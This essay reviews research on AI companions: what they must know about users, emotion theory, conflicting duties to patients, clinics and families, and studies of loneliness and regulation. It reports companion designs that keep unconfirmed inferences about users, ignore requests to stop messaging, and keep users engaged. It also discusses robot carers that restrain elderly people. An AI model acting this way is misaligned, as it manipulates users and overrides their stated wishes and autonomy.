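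Esteve and colleagues also report a finding about trust that should worry designers. Both versions of the assistant had the same timing, and the same kind of operator watched each. Yet two of the three people who heard only instructions found the session long and slow, and thought the assistant was a simple timer, unaware of what they were doing. None of the three who also got chat and trivia found it slow, and they thought the assistant was smart and aware of their actions. Participants were also impressed when the assistant told them that "low" meant setting the stove to three, which they took as a sign of intelligence although the sentence was recorded.

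The chatty group happened to be right that somebody was watching, but they seem to have inferred it from the chat, which an assistant can keep up when nobody is watching. A user who believes that the assistant can see the pan may not think to mention that it is smoking. The team plans a fully automatic version that will use how long each step usually takes, and hopes to add cameras and microphones that recognise what the cook is doing. Timing alone would be a poor guide, because cutting the garlic and adding it to the pan took one participant 48 seconds and another 106.

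## What a companion must know about its user, and whose interests it serves

A camera could show a companion that its user takes twice as long as most people to cut up a clove of garlic, but not why. The user may have arthritis, in which case a different tool could help. Or the user may like garlic very fine and need no help, or may have stopped to think about a phone call and might have forgotten the pan.

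Sloman's account already covers some of what a companion must know about its user. Affordances depend on the agent, so a companion can't work out what its user could do in a kitchen without knowing the user's abilities. Most thirty-year-olds can safely stand on a stool, but someone who gets dizzy when they look up can't. Abilities also change, so a companion that stays for years would have to notice when the stool it recommended last winter is no longer safe for its user.

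The user's wants and worries are less prominent, and the abstract of *Requirements for Artificial Companions* does not mention the user's feelings. But planning and problem solving require a goal, and a companion's plans serve someone else's goal.

In an invented example, a man of eighty-two asks a companion how to change the bulb above his stairs. The companion could tell him correctly where to put the ladder and still give him a poor answer. If he only wants to see the stairs tonight, a plug-in lamp on the landing will do. But he may want to show his daughter, who has started to mention care homes, that he can run the house by himself. In that case, suggesting that he ask her to change the bulb would be the safest answer but about the worst one. The companion could ask what he is really after, but he may not have put it into words even for himself, and he would soon tire of being questioned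 about his motives for such a small task.

A companion must keep its user's goals separate from its own. Sloman's "meta-semantic competence", the ability to describe a belief without sharing it, has to cover wants as well. For example, a companion has to be able to represent a user's wish to climb a ladder without adopting the goal of helping them climb it.

### Emotions and the motives behind them

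Sloman developed a theory of emotion in work separate from the companions chapter. *Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion* (Sloman, 2001) contrasts two ways of defining emotion. Relatively shallow definitions rely on facial expressions, physiological measurements, activity in particular parts of the brain, or the experience of bodily changes and desires. Deeper theories explain emotional states by the mechanisms of an information-processing architecture, meaning the parts of a mind and how they work together. Sloman thought these mechanisms were hard to observe partly because they belong to "virtual machines", which exist at the level of software. For example, a chess program may be defending its queen, but examining the chip would not reveal a queen.

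In Sloman's theory, emotions arise from the way a mind with limited resources handles competing motives. It can't attend to everything it cares about at once, so some concerns must be able to interrupt others, and something has to control the interruptions. In what he called tertiary emotions, that control partly fails. For example, someone who feels guilty tries to read a letter but keeps thinking about what they did. Infatuation works in much the same way. *Mental Perturbance* (2020) calls this kind of state "perturbance" and applies the term to grief and to limerence, the attraction phase of romantic love.

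An account like this can distinguish states that everyday language treats as one. In *The architectural basis of affective states and processes*, Sloman, Chrisley and Scheutz (2005) argued that concepts based on architecture can refine ordinary psychological ones, both for science and for specifying what engineers want to build. They recommended a framework called CogAff, which sorts the components of a mind by type and allows them to run at the same time in different roles.

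The distinction would matter for a companion meant to help its user. A man startled by a bang and a man whose wife died in the spring may both be "upset". The first will probably be fine in a minute, but the second may look calm while he cooks and then leave out a step because he is distracted. Software that reads faces would detect that the first man is upset but could well miss it in the second, even though he is the one who needs help.

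A companion that correctly reads an emotion from a face may still not know its cause. The man with the light bulb may be anxious because he is afraid of falling, or because he is afraid of what his daughter will say when she sees the dark stairs. His face could look the same in both cases, but fear of falling is a reason to keep him off the ladder, while fear of his daughter's reaction is a reason to find him another way to get the job done.

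Romano argued for emotional expression in her chapter of Wilks's collection, *Look, emotion, language and behavior in a believable virtual Companion*. She began with the good friend, who makes you laugh, shares your deepest emotions, and is there to listen and help. She wanted a synthetic companion that could understand emotions as well as express them, and know what its user feels and likes. But her chapter is about what makes a creature in a virtual world believable, and a character can be entirely believable while being wrong about why its user is unhappy.

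Expression has practical uses too. A voice that sounds alarmed when somebody reaches for a hot pan will get a faster response than a pleasant one. A companion that can only be cheerful may be worse than one with no expression. Masthoff doubted that she could cope with one that was always cheerful, although the book's afterword listed cheerfulness when facing difficult problems among a companion's features.

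One of Turkle's interviewees shared Margaret Boden's doubt about real empathy in machines and, as Masthoff reports, wondered how to discuss sibling rivalry with "something that never had a mother". This is a good objection to a machine that claims to share the feeling. It is a weaker objection to a companion meant to help, which could give good advice about a practical problem, such as a user's stairs, even if Boden is right about empathy. An only child can give sensible advice about sibling rivalry, and a program can estimate what somebody feels without feeling anything.

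Her doubt is more convincing when the help is comfort. Part of the comfort of telling a friend about a bereavement is that the friend cares, and a user who thinks a chatbot's sympathy shows that it cares is probably mistaken. One of the ethical questions Masthoff drew from the collection was whether it is acceptable to let people make that mistake.

### What a chatbot records about its user

Levy expected people to fall in love with machines. Sloman had asked the converse question, "What sorts of machines can love?", in the subtitle of an earlier essay. Whether people love a machine and whether it can love are separate questions, as some recent companion software makes unusually clear.

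Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, examined what they call agentic AI companions, which add long-term memory, background activity and scheduled wake-ups to a language model. Such a companion may start up on a timer while its user is out, write a note about an afternoon spent waiting, and then send a message. The user receives something that looks like evidence of longing. On Sloman's theory, longing would involve thoughts of the user breaking in on whatever else the companion was doing and resisting its attempts to put them aside. A timer that starts the program at four o'clock interrupts nothing. (A future system might have competing motives and trouble controlling them, and then the question would be harder.)

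Language models can also suggest what a user's motives might be, because they have learned from a vast amount of writing in which people explain why they did things. A current chatbot that reads about the bulb, the stairs and the daughter can easily suggest that the man is worried about his independence, but it has difficulty knowing whether he is. Feng and colleagues compared four open-source companions with four assistants built on the same mechanisms, and found that the companions more often stored the model's own inferences about the user and the relationship. They note that these records can contain interpretations the user has never confirmed.

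Suppose the companion records "afraid of being a burden" after one conversation with the man about a light bulb. It may then interpret every later request with that fear in mind, and stop suggesting that he call anyone. A human friend can also form a wrong idea and stick to it, but people usually reveal what they think, so the man could correct his friend. He can correct the companion only if he knows that the record exists. To understand his motives well, the companion would need to mark which of its beliefs about him are guesses and be willing to drop them.

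### Who owns the companion?

A companion that understood its user this well would also be useful to other people. Researchers in SERA, another European project, put the Nabaztag rabbit into people's homes for about ten days in 2009 and 2010 for health-related studies, and recorded more than 300 videos of people with it. They took up Sloman's warning about calling the user the companion's "owner". They thought a companion meant for entertainment might belong entirely to its user, but one meant for assistance would also serve institutions.

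Their example is a companion that arrives "by prescription". A clinic installs it to monitor a patient's physical rehabilitation. It also reminds her to take her medication and to measure and report her blood pressure. Her family can ask it how she is, and it alerts them if something seems wrong. Her senior citizens' club uses it to announce events and to encourage her to attend.

These jobs are compatible until the patient does something one of the parties would want to know about. Suppose her knee hurts on Tuesday, so she skips her exercises and asks the companion not to make a fuss. The clinic installed the companion to find out about missed sessions. Her son has asked to be told if anything is wrong, which might include a painful knee. The club would like her to come to Thursday's dance. She would like to go too, and to hear no more about the exercises.

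The companion is in the patient's living room, but the clinic chose what it monitors and somebody else may have paid for it, so calling her the owner does not settle what it should do. It might be sensible for the companion to tell the clinic that she missed a session and why, tell her son nothing, and let her see both decisions. Harder cases would remain, such as when she stops taking her tablets and says it is her own business. The companion then has to respect her choice or call somebody, and she and the clinic could reasonably disagree about which it should do.

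Knowing her motives makes this worse in one respect. A companion that can tell pain from boredom, and boredom from despair, can help her much better than one that registers only "exercises not done", but it also has far more to report. In place of an abstract, Boden's *Conversationalists and confidants* has the single line "Conversationalists, maybe – but confidants?" That doubt has a practical basis here, because a companion that also answers to the clinic and the family is not much of a confidant, whether or not it is capable of empathy.

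Noel and Amanda Sharkey's chapter in the same collection considers a more drastic case. According to Masthoff, it discusses robot carers that might restrain an elderly person for doing something potentially dangerous, such as taking a knife out of a drawer. The person probably wants to prepare food. A robot that could recognise the danger but not this purpose would be a nuisance. Even a robot that could recognise the purpose might stop the person if it followed the care home's rules about risk.

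### When the other party is the company

Companion chatbots always involve a party besides the user, the business that runs them, so they don't fit SERA's simple case, even though most people use them for companionship and no clinic is involved. The business usually holds the chatbot's memories and can change its character overnight. It also needs people to keep using the product. Often this does no harm, because people tend to stay with something that is good for them. But the business's interests conflict with the user's when the user would do better to close the app and ring a friend.

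Feng and colleagues cite earlier research documenting conversational designs that discourage users from leaving. They studied the stage before any conversation, when a developer decides what a companion may do. They read the code, prompts and settings of twelve open-source projects without running them, so they can describe how the systems were set up but not how they behaved.

The companions and the assistants had much the same mechanisms for remembering things and contacting users. Assistants used them to continue a task, while companions could get in touch just for the sake of the relationship, and more often used the user's absence as material for a story about their own day. The most troubling difference is in how they treated refusals. If a user asks a companion to stop messaging, a system designed for the user's benefit would message less. The companions more often added the refusal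 to the record of the relationship for the model to interpret.

In both groups, whether a limit held depended on how the developer had written it. A limit in code can stop the program from sending a message after ten at night. If the limit is only an instruction in the prompt, the model may still send one. The user can't tell from the conversation which kind of limit it is.

The study covered open-source projects, not commercial apps whose code is closed, so it does not show that any company put revenue ahead of its users. It does suggest that developers don't need such a motive to build a companion that writes first and treats the user's silence as a reason to write. A developer who wants a companion to seem attached to its user will be tempted to build it this way, and a company that profits from frequent use would have no reason to object.

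People who build their own companions come closest to owning them, but the ten whom Feng and colleagues interviewed still depended on general-purpose models supplied by somebody else. All were women aged 19 to 37, nine described their companions as romantic partners, and six had no programming experience before they started. They had set up the memories and timers themselves and understood how these worked, yet they still felt that their companions made choices of their own. They tended to see this freedom in the decisions they had left to the model. They could also add enforced restrictions, which users of an ordinary app cannot do, and usually did so after something had broken down.

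### Loneliness, dependence and well-being

Many users seem to get advice, encouragement, a chance to talk about private matters, and a sense of company from their companions, according to studies that Feng and colleagues review. It is less clear whether they are better off after weeks or months.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, 2025) reports a four-week randomised experiment run partly by researchers at OpenAI. The 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot, about eleven a day each. The researchers varied whether the chatbot used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and whether the conversations were open-ended, personal or non-personal.

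At first, people who used voice seemed less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. Personal conversations made people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less emotionally dependent. In all conditions, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent, showed more problematic use, and socialised less.

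The last result, about daily use, is the most striking, but it is also the least secure because it is a correlation. The experiment randomly assigned the kind of chatbot and the kind of conversation, but not the amount of daily use, and lonely people may chat more. Everyone in the experiment had a chatbot, so the comparisons can't show whether four weeks with one are better or worse than four weeks without.

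*Living with AI Companions* (2026) covers a longer period. Its researchers surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. The researchers counted use as zero for the 108 returning participants who had given up chatbots altogether, and the results were consistent without them. They also adjusted statistically for possible differences between the 63% who never returned and the rest.

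A year's gap is a real improvement on a single survey, but it doesn't rule out other causes. Someone who moves to a new town may see fewer friends, feel worse, and talk to a chatbot more, all because of the move. Less human contact is also a smaller worry for people who had hardly any to lose. For a housebound widower the alternative to a companion may be the television, and nobody should assume that a result about Character.AI's users applies to him. (Wilks had hoped that companions would last a lifetime, and about a quarter of those who answered the second survey had stopped within roughly a year.)

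Both studies concern attachment and its effects, which the abstract of Sloman's chapter does not discuss. A chatbot could have every competence he lists and still leave its users lonelier. Neither study tested whether the chatbots gave good advice or understood what their users wanted, and the results neither support nor weaken his claims about sight, reasoning and planning.

One of Fang's findings does apply to helping companions. Among heavy users, non-personal conversation was associated with greater dependence. Much of what a helping companion does, such as explaining a boiler or planning a meal, would be non-personal, so designers can't assume that keeping to practical matters prevents dependence. People who trusted the chatbot more also tended to become more emotionally dependent on it. A helper needs some trust to be useful, but this evidence suggests its makers should watch for emotional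 dependence as well.

### What the law asks of companion chatbots

Regulators have started to treat companion chatbots as a separate kind of product. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots that act as companions, using its Section 6(b) power to require information from companies. The next month California enacted SB 243, which Feng and colleagues describe as setting disclosure and safety requirements for companion chatbot platforms. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* that the law also lets people sue without waiting for a regulator to act. Mills also lists settlements in five wrongful-death cases and a €5 million fine against Replika in Italy under European data protection law.

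*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) concludes that existing law struggles with the harms particular to these products. Disclosure illustrates the problem, because telling users that the companion is a machine corrects only one false belief, and they may already know it is a machine, as the women who built their own companions did. To answer Sloman's question about ownership, users need to know things like who can read what the companion has recorded, who can change its instructions, and who benefits when it sends a message at midnight. Feng and colleagues want users to be able to inspect, revise and enforce these settings. The patient with the sore knee could then find out before Tuesday what her son will be told.
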